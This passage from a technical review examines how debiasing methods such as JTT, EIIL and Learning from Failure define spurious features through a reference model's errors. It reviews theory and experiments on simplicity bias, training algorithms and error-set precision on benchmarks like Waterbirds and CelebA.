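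With two classes, $e$ and $y$ together determine the prediction, because a wrong answer can only be the other class, but with ten digits $e$ doesn't distinguish between the nine possible wrong answers for each digit. Some methods also replace the yes-or-no variable with a graded one, so that an example can conflict with the spurious feature to some degree. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) weights each example by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the correct label.

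The proof by Creager and colleagues about the most informative split starts with a reference model known to use only the spurious feature, and derives the split from that feature. The methods work in the opposite direction, splitting the data by the model's errors and treating the feature behind the split as spurious. The proof doesn't cover that step, and a reference model that used only a legitimate but imperfect feature would produce the same kind of split.

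### What changes with the reference model

If the definition refers to $f_b$, the features that count as spurious depend on the reference model, even when the images are the same. In the simplest case, a large network is trained long enough to fit every training image, so its error set is empty and nothing in the dataset counts as spurious. Such a network can still rely on the background, as the one Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did.

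Smaller training choices can also affect which features a model relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit later. Using fewer images per training step reduced the reliance on colour.

The size of the network also matters. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and added an artificial shortcut to 30% of the training images, such as a short line that was red for one class and blue for the other. They then tried to identify the images with the line from the weights alone. They were right for 91.5% of the images with weights from a tiny network and 70.0% with weights from a full-sized network, the same as guessing that no image had the line.

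Which feature counts as spurious can also depend on the dataset. Creager and colleagues used two-class digits whose colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images, and varied how many labels they flipped at random. When they flipped 25% of the labels, shape agreed with the label only 75% of the time, so ERM learned colour and EIIL worked as intended. When they flipped less than 10%, shape was the better predictor, so ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. Under the implicit definition, shape became the spurious feature because the labels were more accurate. EIIL did well at every noise level when the reference model was hand-coded to read only colour.

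A cue that the reference model ignores can never count as spurious, however unreliable it is. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, the background agrees with the label in 95% of the images, and a photographer's watermark agrees with it in 80%, independently of the background within each bird type. A model that uses only these two cues does best by following the background whenever they disagree, so it misclassifies exactly the images with a misleading background. The watermark agrees with the label in 80% of those images and 80% of the rest, so it looks stable across the two groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) proves more generally that, with two such cues of unequal strength, the best classifier under an invariant learner's objective still depends on the weaker one.

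Conversely, any cue that the reference model learns first counts as spurious, even if it is legitimate. If a reference model learned to recognise webbed feet before anything else, ducks with their feet under water would be the conflicting examples, and the second model would learn to rely less on feet.

### Two claims about easy features

Papers on these methods often run together two claims about features that are easy to learn:

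- A spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.
- An easy feature is spurious.

The claim about harm concerns features already identified as spurious, so it doesn't establish how many easy features are legitimate. If a survey of many datasets found 40 easy features, 10 spurious and 30 legitimate, every harmful spurious feature could be among those 10, as the claim predicts, yet three quarters of the easy features would be legitimate.

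When a reference model finds an easy feature, the developer can justify training against it only if easy features are spurious, at least in the dataset at hand. The claim about harm implies this only if the developer also knows that the dataset contains a harmful spurious feature and that the reference model has learned this feature and nothing else. Nam and colleagues admit that their method requires this yes-or-no knowledge.

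### Evidence that easy spurious features do the damage

Nam and colleagues tested the claim about harm by swapping the roles of two features. One can use their coloured digits to train a network to name the digit, with colour as the spurious feature, or to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature. They did the same with the photographs in which the type of image corruption predicts the object. All test accuracies below are for images where the two features are unrelated:

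| Target | Spurious feature | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers this accuracy compared with training on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. Colour is a malignant bias when the task is to recognise digits, but digits are a benign bias when the task is to recognise colour, although the association is equally strong in both directions. They attribute this to colour being easier to learn than digits, so that a network relies on colour when colour predicts the label.

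The same experiment contains a counterexample to the claim that easy features are spurious. Colour is the easy feature in both arrangements, but in one of them the network is supposed to use it.

Nam and colleagues infer which feature is easier from how the networks end up behaving, so a separate measure of ease would make the evidence stronger. Such a measure is hard to define for natural images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to formalise simplicity leave unclear what makes a feature of a photograph easy or difficult.

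*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses *prediction depth*, which Baldock and colleagues proposed in 2021. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a new representation of it. At each layer, one predicts the image's class from the classes of the 29 training images with the most similar representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes. An image is easy for a network if its prediction depth is only a layer or two.

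Murali and colleagues then define when a spurious feature $s$ is harmful for a model $M$. Let $\Psi_M$ be the difficulty of predicting the training labels, measured for example by average prediction depth. The feature is harmful if and only if

$$\Psi_M(X,y) \;<\; \Psi_M(X,y \mid \mathrm{do}(s)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s)$ means intervening on the data to break the link between $s$ and the label. In other words, a spurious feature is harmful if removing its link to the label makes the task harder for that model.

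To find out whether this kind of harm matches a loss of accuracy, they built a dataset called Dominoes by stacking two small pictures on top of each other. The bottom picture carries the core feature and the top one the spurious feature. In training, both predict the label perfectly, so the training labels give the network no reason to prefer one to the other. For the test, Murali and colleagues blanked out the top picture. The average prediction depth of each component is in brackets:

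| Spurious picture (top) | Core picture (bottom) | Easier feature | Test accuracy from the core picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | Core | 98.95% |
| Digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | Spurious | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | Core | 98.30% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | Spurious | 50.48% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | Core | 99.5% |
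| Japanese character, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | Spurious | 68.78% |

With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%. The network used the core picture and lost almost no accuracy when the spurious picture was harder, but it learned almost nothing usable about the core picture when the spurious picture was clearly easier. In the last row, where the depths are close together, results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

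I think this is good evidence that spurious features do damage when they are easier than the core feature. It doesn't help identify which features are spurious, since the easier picture was the core one in half of the six datasets. The inequality wouldn't help either, because breaking the link between an easy *core* feature and the label would also make the task harder. Murali and colleagues know that $s$ is spurious from a separate condition, that its correlation with the label is absent from the test data.

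They also illustrate how one feature can be harmful for one model and benign for another. The task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and in training every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network sensitive to each pixel's position, learns to use the patch and does poorly when the patch's position is randomized. Deep Sets, a design that cuts the image into pieces and ignores where each piece came from, cannot distinguish the left corner from the right, so the patch does not harm its performance.

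This matters for methods whose two models have different architectures. If the reference model were a Deep Sets network and the final model a perceptron, the patch would never show up in the error set, and the final model could still learn to use the patch. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this mismatch by using the same architecture for both models.

### The case for distrusting easy features

Dagaev and colleagues give the most explicit argument for treating easy features as spurious. Recognising objects is hard. Brains do it well with billions of neurons shaped by millions of years of evolution, and engineers have worked on it for decades, so a trivial rule is unlikely to solve it. If a very simple network appears to succeed, it has probably found a feature that works only in the training context. For example, green grass might help it recognise horses in Spain but would fail in snowy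 Siberia. They call this the *too-good-to-be-true prior*, a belief adopted before seeing which features a particular dataset contains.

They write that nobody can know with perfect confidence what is a shortcut, but that all shortcuts are simple. To infer from this that simple solutions are shortcuts, they rely on the problem being difficult. Of the eleven earlier methods they compare with their own, they list five, including Learning from Failure, as making this assumption.

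Measurements by Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the prior works much better for hard problems than for easy ones. On a 200-class set of photographs, a tiny network reached only 8.5% accuracy. When they gave each class its own artificial texture, it reached 70.1%, a sign that it may have used a shortcut. On handwritten digits, a model with no hidden layers reached 97.0% when colour revealed the answer, but it also reached 90.8% on ordinary digits with no added shortcut. Assuming that such a simple model could find only shortcuts would therefore have been wrong for the ordinary digits.

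They found a similar pattern with their method for training the larger network. It generally helped less with pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the tiny network had learned real differences between them. They also concede that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable reference network.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that one easy feature could solve a hard problem by itself, but that feature could still be a proper part of the solution. For example, webbed feet alone will not identify every waterbird, but a good bird classifier should still use them.

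Murali and colleagues treat ease of learning more cautiously, as a warning sign. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and found that its predictions for many images were already fixed in the early layers, although radiologists find the diagnosis difficult. Heat maps of those layers highlighted irrelevant artefacts and chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. People examined the feature and used medical knowledge before they called it spurious, a step that JTT does not include.

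At the other extreme, *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) adopts the principle that spurious correlations are simple enough for a linear model to capture. To predict income from census data, the paper trains a linear model and deletes any feature whose weight is more than twice the average. This removes capital gains, which the paper describes as a data leak. But capital gains are a source of income, and a large weight in a linear model is no evidence that they are irrelevant to income.

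### How the implicit definition compares with others

The implicit definition can't be tested against a standard one, because none exists. Li and colleagues argue that existing accounts share two conditions. A shortcut is easy to learn, and it is incorrect, meaning that a model that learned only the shortcut could not solve the task in general. Their own definition, like the implicit one, depends on the model. Roughly, one feature is a shortcut relative to another if differences in the first mislead the model more than differences in the second, for instance by making it give different answers to two inputs with the same true label.

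The two definitions are close if all the training labels are correct. Li and colleagues' formula implies that the output of an ordinary imperfect classifier is a shortcut relative to the core feature. But they also prove that a core feature, which by their definition matches the true label on every input, cannot be a shortcut for any model. When some labels are wrong, however, the implicit definition can count a core feature as spurious. In Creager and colleagues' digits with few flipped labels, the reference model learned the core feature, and its errors marked that feature as spurious.

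Most researchers use the word less formally. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and sorted their reasons for objecting to a correlation into four "frames". They also counted the papers that relied on causation, which is the usual criterion in statistics. A paper could fall into more than one category:

| Reason | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
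|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causation | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

**Generalisability.** *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts this criterion into symbols. Split the input into a core part $z_c$ and a spurious part $z_s$. During training, $z_s$ carries information about the label that $z_c$ lacks, and during deployment it carries none:

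$$z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_s \perp y \mid z_c \;\text{ in deployment}.$$

Like the generalisability criterion, the implicit definition treats a spurious feature as useful in training, but it has no condition on deployment. If a horse detector will only work in green Spanish fields, grass is not spurious by the generalisability criterion, but a reference model trained on the same photographs would still mark it as spurious. The reverse can happen too. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which every even digit comes with a small composite number in the corner and every odd digit with a prime. If that link is absent at deployment, it is spurious by the generalisability criterion. But primes are too hard for a network to recognise, so they never affect its errors.

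The implicit definition fits Waterbirds better in one respect. The bird fully determines the label, so the background adds no information for anyone who can identify the bird, and the training condition in the formula fails. The background is useful only to a model that has not learned to recognise birds well, so we have to refer to a particular model to describe that usefulness.

**Relevance.** By this criterion, the Waterbirds background is spurious because the task is about birds, however easy the background is for a network to learn. Bell and Wang object that papers rarely define "relevant", and that what counts as relevant often depends on which labels are available. For example, an ImageNet picture of a man holding a tench is labelled "tench", and there is no "angler" class, so researchers treat the man as irrelevant. A reference model might well pick him out as spurious too, but only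 if his presence were easy to learn and predicted the label.

**Harmfulness.** Here "harm" means social or ethical harm, whereas Murali and colleagues mean damage to a model's ability to generalise. Bell and Wang note that online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups are a stable predictor of toxicity. A filter that uses this correlation will still penalise innocent comments. If the reference model relies on such mentions, innocent comments that contain them will end up in the error set, and both definitions will count the feature as spurious. But a model could infer a protected attribute from subtle cues that a weak reference model never learns, and the reference model's errors would not show this.

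**Human-likeness.** Networks often recognise objects by texture where people use shape, so the feature a network learns first may well be one that people would not use. The too-good-to-be-true prior uses a similar comparison, in which a problem's difficulty depends partly on what brains need to solve it. But people also use easy cues, which would be spurious under the implicit definition. Bell and Wang also question human-likeness as a standard, because human perception varies between cultures and developers of medical systems often want to outperform people.

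**Causation.** A reference model learns correlations, and its errors don't show which features cause the label. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, treat the direct causes of the label as the features to keep, and prove that inputs and labels alone cannot identify them. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85%. Either one could be the cause and the other spurious, and the data could be the same. Any method that works without further information must add an assumption. According to Lin and colleagues, JTT, EIIL and Learning from Failure assume that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes JTT's version, that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones, as a demanding condition that still lacks theoretical justification.

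## Why do networks often learn the spurious feature first?

When JTT, EIIL and Learning from Failure appeared, the evidence that networks learn spurious features first came mostly from experiments. Theorists have since worked out when this happens in simplified networks. Other recent results show that more data or a different training algorithm can reverse the order.

Researchers call the underlying tendency *simplicity bias*: training finds simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them.

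### What happens to the losses

Nam and colleagues recorded the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples. When the task was to name coloured digits and colour was the spurious feature, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on conflicting examples first rose, and started to fall only once the loss on aligned examples was near zero. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the spurious feature, the two loss curves were almost identical.

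The rise in loss on the conflicting examples shows that the network has become more confident in wrong answers, because of a pattern it picked up from other examples. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. If the network had only been slow to learn the conflicting examples, their loss would have stayed near 2.3.

Something similar happens on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a standard image network and split each training image of a landbird on land into bird and background. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's output for each part. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

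### A model with two features

Fazla and Hashemi explain this with a simple model. The label *y* and the spurious attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a fraction α of the training examples. The network's score is the sum of a core part, which depends only on the bird, and a spurious part, which depends only on the background. Each part has a strength, $\beta_c$ or $\beta_s$, which measures how much a training step on one example changes that part's output on the others. The analysis uses the *neural tangent kernel*, an approximation for very wide networks in which the score is a linear function of the network's parameters.

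At the start the score is zero, and every example pulls it towards its own label with the same force, one half. For the core part, all these pulls agree. For the spurious part, the aligned examples pull one way and the conflicting examples pull the other way, so the net pull is only α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 times as large. The initial speeds of learning are therefore

$$\text{core: } \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2},$$

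and the network learns the spurious feature faster if and only if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

Suppose the background has strength 1 and the bird 0.8. The outcome then depends on how often they agree:

| Agreement α | $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ | $\beta_c$ | Faster feature | Initial speed of the correct label's score, aligned examples | Same, conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Core | +0.75 | +0.05 |
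| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither | +0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Spurious | +0.85 | −0.05 |

The last two columns are the sum and the difference of the two speeds. On a conflicting example, the features push the score in opposite directions, so it moves towards the wrong label whenever the spurious feature is faster. Fazla and Hashemi prove that under this condition, the loss is initially below its starting value on every aligned example and above it on every conflicting one. This matches the start of the curves that Nam and colleagues recorded.

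However, the effect can be very weak. In the same equations with α = 0.95, the probability of the correct label on conflicting examples drops only to about 49% before recovering. With a core strength of 0.1, it would drop to about 13%. So an early-stopped reference model will make clear mistakes on the conflicting examples only if the spurious feature is much stronger than the core feature.

In a more realistic version of the model, the strengths of the background and the bird vary from example to example. The loss on a conflicting example rises only if its background is strong enough relative to its bird. For instance, the loss might fall from the start for a waterbird in front of a faint strip of grass, but not for one in a dense forest. So the errors may not include every conflicting example, even when the theory favours these methods.

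An earlier theorem gives almost the same condition without splitting the network into two parts. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network in its first training steps, when it behaves much like a linear model. It defines a feature's strength as its squared magnitude in the input. If the classes are equally large, the condition is the one above; otherwise, each class has its own threshold. In Waterbirds, 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water, but so are 184 landbirds, which leaves a net 873. For the network to learn water before waterbirds, the background would have to be about 1.27 times (1,113/873) as strong as the bird. For landbirds, the same calculation gives only 1.07.

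Neither analysis shows how to measure the strength of a forest or a duck in a real photograph. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave the two strengths unknown, so their condition can explain why a network learned the background first, but it can't predict whether this will happen on a new dataset.

### Why the core feature then falls behind

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) specify what makes a feature hard to learn. Their inputs are lists of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and each feature is a *parity*, the product of some of those values. Flipping any one of them flips the product, so knowing all but one doesn't help you predict it. This makes a parity of many values hard to learn. The core feature is a parity of *c* values and always matches the label. The spurious feature is a parity of *s* other values, where *s* is less than *c*, and matches the label in a fraction α of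 the examples.

At the start of training, the gradient (the direction and size of the first adjustment) is larger for the values that belong to a feature than for irrelevant ones. Qiu and colleagues calculate the size of this gap:

$$\text{core: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,G_c, \qquad \text{spurious: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2\alpha-1)\,G_s.$$

*G* depends only on *n* and the number of values in the feature, and it shrinks by a factor of roughly *n* for every two extra values. The factor 2α − 1 is unchanged, and $G_c$ and $G_s$ replace the strengths. With 101 inputs, $G$ is almost 100 times as large for a two-value parity as for a four-value parity, so the spurious feature would have the larger initial gradient even if it agreed with the label only 51% of the time.

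Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the core feature more slowly than it otherwise would. A network that uses only the spurious feature does best by giving a probability of α to the label that the feature suggests. How strongly an example still pulls on the network is one minus the probability of its correct label, which is 1 − α for aligned examples and α for conflicting ones. All examples pull towards the core feature, since it is right on all of them, so the average pull is

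$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

Without a spurious link, the network would still be at chance, with an average pull of one half. The link therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4α(1 − α).

In the invented set of 100 photographs, the aligned images and the conflicting ones each have a total pull of 4.75. For the background these pulls cancel, but for the bird they add up to 9.5, compared with 50 for a network at chance, or 19%. Five images supply half of what remains. The factor falls quickly as the correlation gets stronger:

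| Agreement α | Gradient for the core feature, relative to no spurious link |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 0% |

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until α reached about 0.8, then increased sharply. Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, as long as it kept receiving new examples. With a limited training set, slower learning led to worse final results. The network also kept the spurious feature after learning the core feature, at least when the correlation was strong.

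The last row of the table may help explain a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Each half predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained, whatever its size, used only the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change its answers. But the 2026 work also reports finding networks that do use the photographs, so the data don't rule out such a solution.

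The calculation of the slowdown assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature while the rest has learned almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues saw networks divide in roughly this way but did not prove that they must. They also found that the periods in which the network learns each feature can overlap, which matters most when the features are about equally hard to learn.

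### A proof for a whole training run

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) drops most of these simplifications. It tracks an ordinary two-layer network during training with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in proportion to the gradient after each small batch of examples.

Each input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same (exclusive or, or XOR), so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut because it equals the label in most examples. The remaining values are noise.

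Each neuron has a weight on the third value and a weight on its own output. If the two have opposite signs, the neuron pushes the answer away from what the shortcut suggests. Training removes these mismatches in a very short first phase. The weight on the third value then grows exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar rate, but the gradient gives them a much smaller initial boost, and the network soon outputs the third value as its answer. For the rest of training, the aligned examples have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient. The weight on the third value grows more slowly, but the XOR weights almost stop growing.

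As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even though the network has been trained on roughly enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

The full result requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. The part about the early phases does not, so the network learns the shortcut first even when that share stays fixed. What happens later can then be quite different. In simulations with 100 values and enough conflicting examples, several neurons took up the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. A calculation for a single idealised neuron gives the growth rate of the XOR weights at this stage as

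$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which contains the same product 2α(1 − α) as the slowdown for parities. The rate is about 0.28 at α = 0.95 and 0.09 at α = 0.99, so the core feature takes about three times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case.

These results give some support to JTT's early stopping. The end of the early phases sets the earliest point for collecting errors, because errors made before then may have little to do with the shortcut. If conflicting examples are common enough for the core feature to catch up, there is also a latest point. That would fit the window of 40 to 60 epochs that worked for JTT on Waterbirds, although a network whose inputs are three meaningful values is very different from one whose inputs are photographs.

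### More data can change which feature wins

All these theories concern the order of learning within one training run. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask which feature a network relies on at the end, and how this depends on the number of training examples *N*. They treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. One first describes a model and then uses it to encode the labels:

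$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the model} + N \times \text{average bits per label}.$$

A simple model takes few bits to describe, but if it predicts badly, each label takes more bits to encode. The model's description makes up most of the total length when there are few examples, and the encoded labels make up most of it when there are many.

Suppose colour gives the correct label 75% of the time and digit shape always does. Encoding each label then takes about 0.81 bits if the model uses only colour, and none if it uses shape. If a model that recognises shapes takes 2,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the total description of model and labels becomes shorter with shape at about 2,500 examples. If colour were correct 95% of the time, this would take about 7,000 examples.

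To test this, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using training sets of many sizes. In one experiment, colour agreed with the label 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on many relied on shape.

In another experiment, the complex feature was the spurious one. Wrong labels limited shape to 85% accuracy, and colour alone did not predict the label because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed which meaning applied, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. Networks relied on shape when trained on a medium amount of data and switched to the patterns when trained on more. Using a reference model trained on the medium amount would therefore define shape as spurious, while using one trained on the larger amount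 would define the patterns as spurious.

Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. I find this fairly convincing for these images, but Marty and colleagues used only small networks on a simple task with features that are easy to separate. They also trained each network until it stopped improving, so their results apply less directly to a reference model that developers stop early.

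### The training algorithm matters too

According to the theories of learning order, networks learn the spurious feature first because it has a larger gradient and SGD takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. *Muon*, a newer training algorithm that many developers have adopted, removes much of this advantage by rescaling the update of each weight matrix so that all its independent directions have about the same size.

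Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon in a simple linear network. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. The simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first because they have less far to go.

They then added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that identified the digit. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel and the shape indicated different digits in test images, the final SGD network followed the shape more often and the final Muon network followed the pixel more often, although both were trained on the same data.

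The result also depended on the brightness of the pixel. SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel when it was faint, because SGD's bias favoured the stronger feature, the digit's shape, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. These are the best accuracies at any point in training, and a developer would need test images without the spurious pixel to stop at that point. Still, the experiment shows that simplicity bias can protect a network from a spurious feature as well as expose it to one, since SGD did not favour the faint pixel even though it is about as simple a feature as one could design.

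Earlier work had mostly found that SGD's bias does harm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, using images in which the colour of a small corner patch, red or green, revealed the answer. With the colours swapped in the test images, a network trained with SGD was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam, another common algorithm.

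The size of the steps also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that, as a network learned to rely on colour in coloured digits, single large updates repeatedly "reset" this reliance, presumably when the network got conflicting examples wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that starting from a network already trained on other images also helped, making networks rely much less on the spurious feature in their experiments with pairs of pictures and with Waterbirds.

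### What this means for a definition based on learning order

Fazla and Hashemi's formula can be written for any feature, whether or not people consider it spurious. If feature *i* has strength $\beta_i$ and agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the examples, its initial speed is

$$\frac{\beta_i(2\alpha_i-1)}{2}.$$

This expression has no term for whether the feature is relevant to the task or will still work in other settings. In their model, the core feature differs from the spurious one only in that it always agrees with the label. If the bird had strength 1 and the background 0.8, the network would learn the bird faster at every value of α, and the bird would count as spurious under a definition based on learning order.

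Networks may not prefer simple features for their simplicity. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how networks change during training, reviews evidence that they learn differences between class averages first and more complex statistics only later. It then suggests that networks may actually prefer patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, and that in nature such patterns also tend to be simple. If so, a feature would be learned first partly because it is common, and core features are usually common too.

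Under the theory, a developer also needs to know more specifically that the spurious feature is much stronger than the core feature and agrees with the label on almost all examples. The developer can't learn this from the loss curves. Nam and colleagues could draw separate curves for aligned and conflicting digits because they had chosen the colours themselves. Without group labels, a developer can see that the loss is rising on some examples, but not which feature is causing the rise.

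## How closely do the errors match the groups people annotated?

The standard benchmarks have annotated groups, so researchers can check whether the final model improves and whether the reference model's errors match those groups. The final models improve, often by a lot, but the errors match only loosely.

### What the methods gained

Liu and colleagues tuned five methods on each of four datasets and measured worst-group accuracy:

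| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments comparison is a little unfair to group DRO, which can't handle overlapping groups, so it trained on four coarse groups but was scored on the worst of sixteen overlapping ones. JTT's average accuracy was lower than ERM's, by between 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 on CelebA.

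On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues started from a weaker ERM model. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, and group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. On CivilComments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, and group DRO reached 69.8%. The gain was largest on the two-class coloured digits, where the test images reverse the link between colour and label. ERM classified 13.8% of these images correctly, and EIIL classified 68.4% correctly. A model that recognised every digit would score 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

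For Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure reports accuracy on test images in which colour and digit are unrelated, rather than worst-group accuracy. With 99.5% aligned training examples, its method reached 63.4%, compared with 35.3% for ERM and 59.7% for group DRO, which had the colour labels. With 95% aligned examples, the method reached 85.4%, compared with 77.6% for ERM and 84.5% for group DRO. So group DRO isn't always an upper limit for methods that have to guess the groups.

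### Inside JTT's error set

Liu and colleagues used the group annotations, which JTT had not seen in training, to check its error sets. They took the group on which ERM had done worst and calculated two figures. *Recall* is the fraction of that group that ended up in the error set, and *precision* is the fraction of the error set that belongs to that group. The last column below follows from the other three:

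| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training data | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

Recall is high except on MultiNLI, but precision is low on every dataset. On Waterbirds, four out of five images in the error set show something other than a waterbird on land.

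To find out what they are, one can rebuild the error set from the published figures. A recall of 87.5% means 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and if these are 19.1% of the error set, it has about 257 images. For each group, Liu and colleagues also give the *enrichment*, which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Landbirds on water, for example, are 3.8% of the training data and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they are about 27% of the error set, or 69 images. The same calculation works for the other groups:

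| Group | Type | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of error set | Fraction of the group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | conflicting | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | conflicting | 6.97 | 69 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | aligned | 2.40 | 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | aligned | 0.02 | 4 | 1% | 0.1% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. The error set also misses most of the landbirds on water. For the two conflicting groups combined, the error set has a recall of 49% and a precision of 46%.

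Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is responsible. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network that is uncertain about an image will usually be right if it predicts "landbird". An early-stopped network is uncertain about many images, and the reference model misclassified about 17% of all waterbirds but only 2% of all landbirds. Its errors therefore reflect both its reliance on the background and a bias toward the more common class. Both make it more likely to misclassify a waterbird on land, but for a landbird on water, the bias toward the common class counteracts the effect of the background.

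The errors still depend heavily on the background, but this is visible only when comparing birds of the same type. A waterbird on land was about seven times as likely to be in the error set as a waterbird on water, and for landbirds the ratio between the two backgrounds is in the hundreds.

CelebA shows the same pattern more strongly. Its error set has about 14,000 photographs. Roughly 9% show blond men and 76% show blond women, although only 15% of the people in the training data are blond. The reference model misclassified nearly half of the blond women. Being a woman is supposed to be the cue for "blond", so the blond women are aligned examples too.

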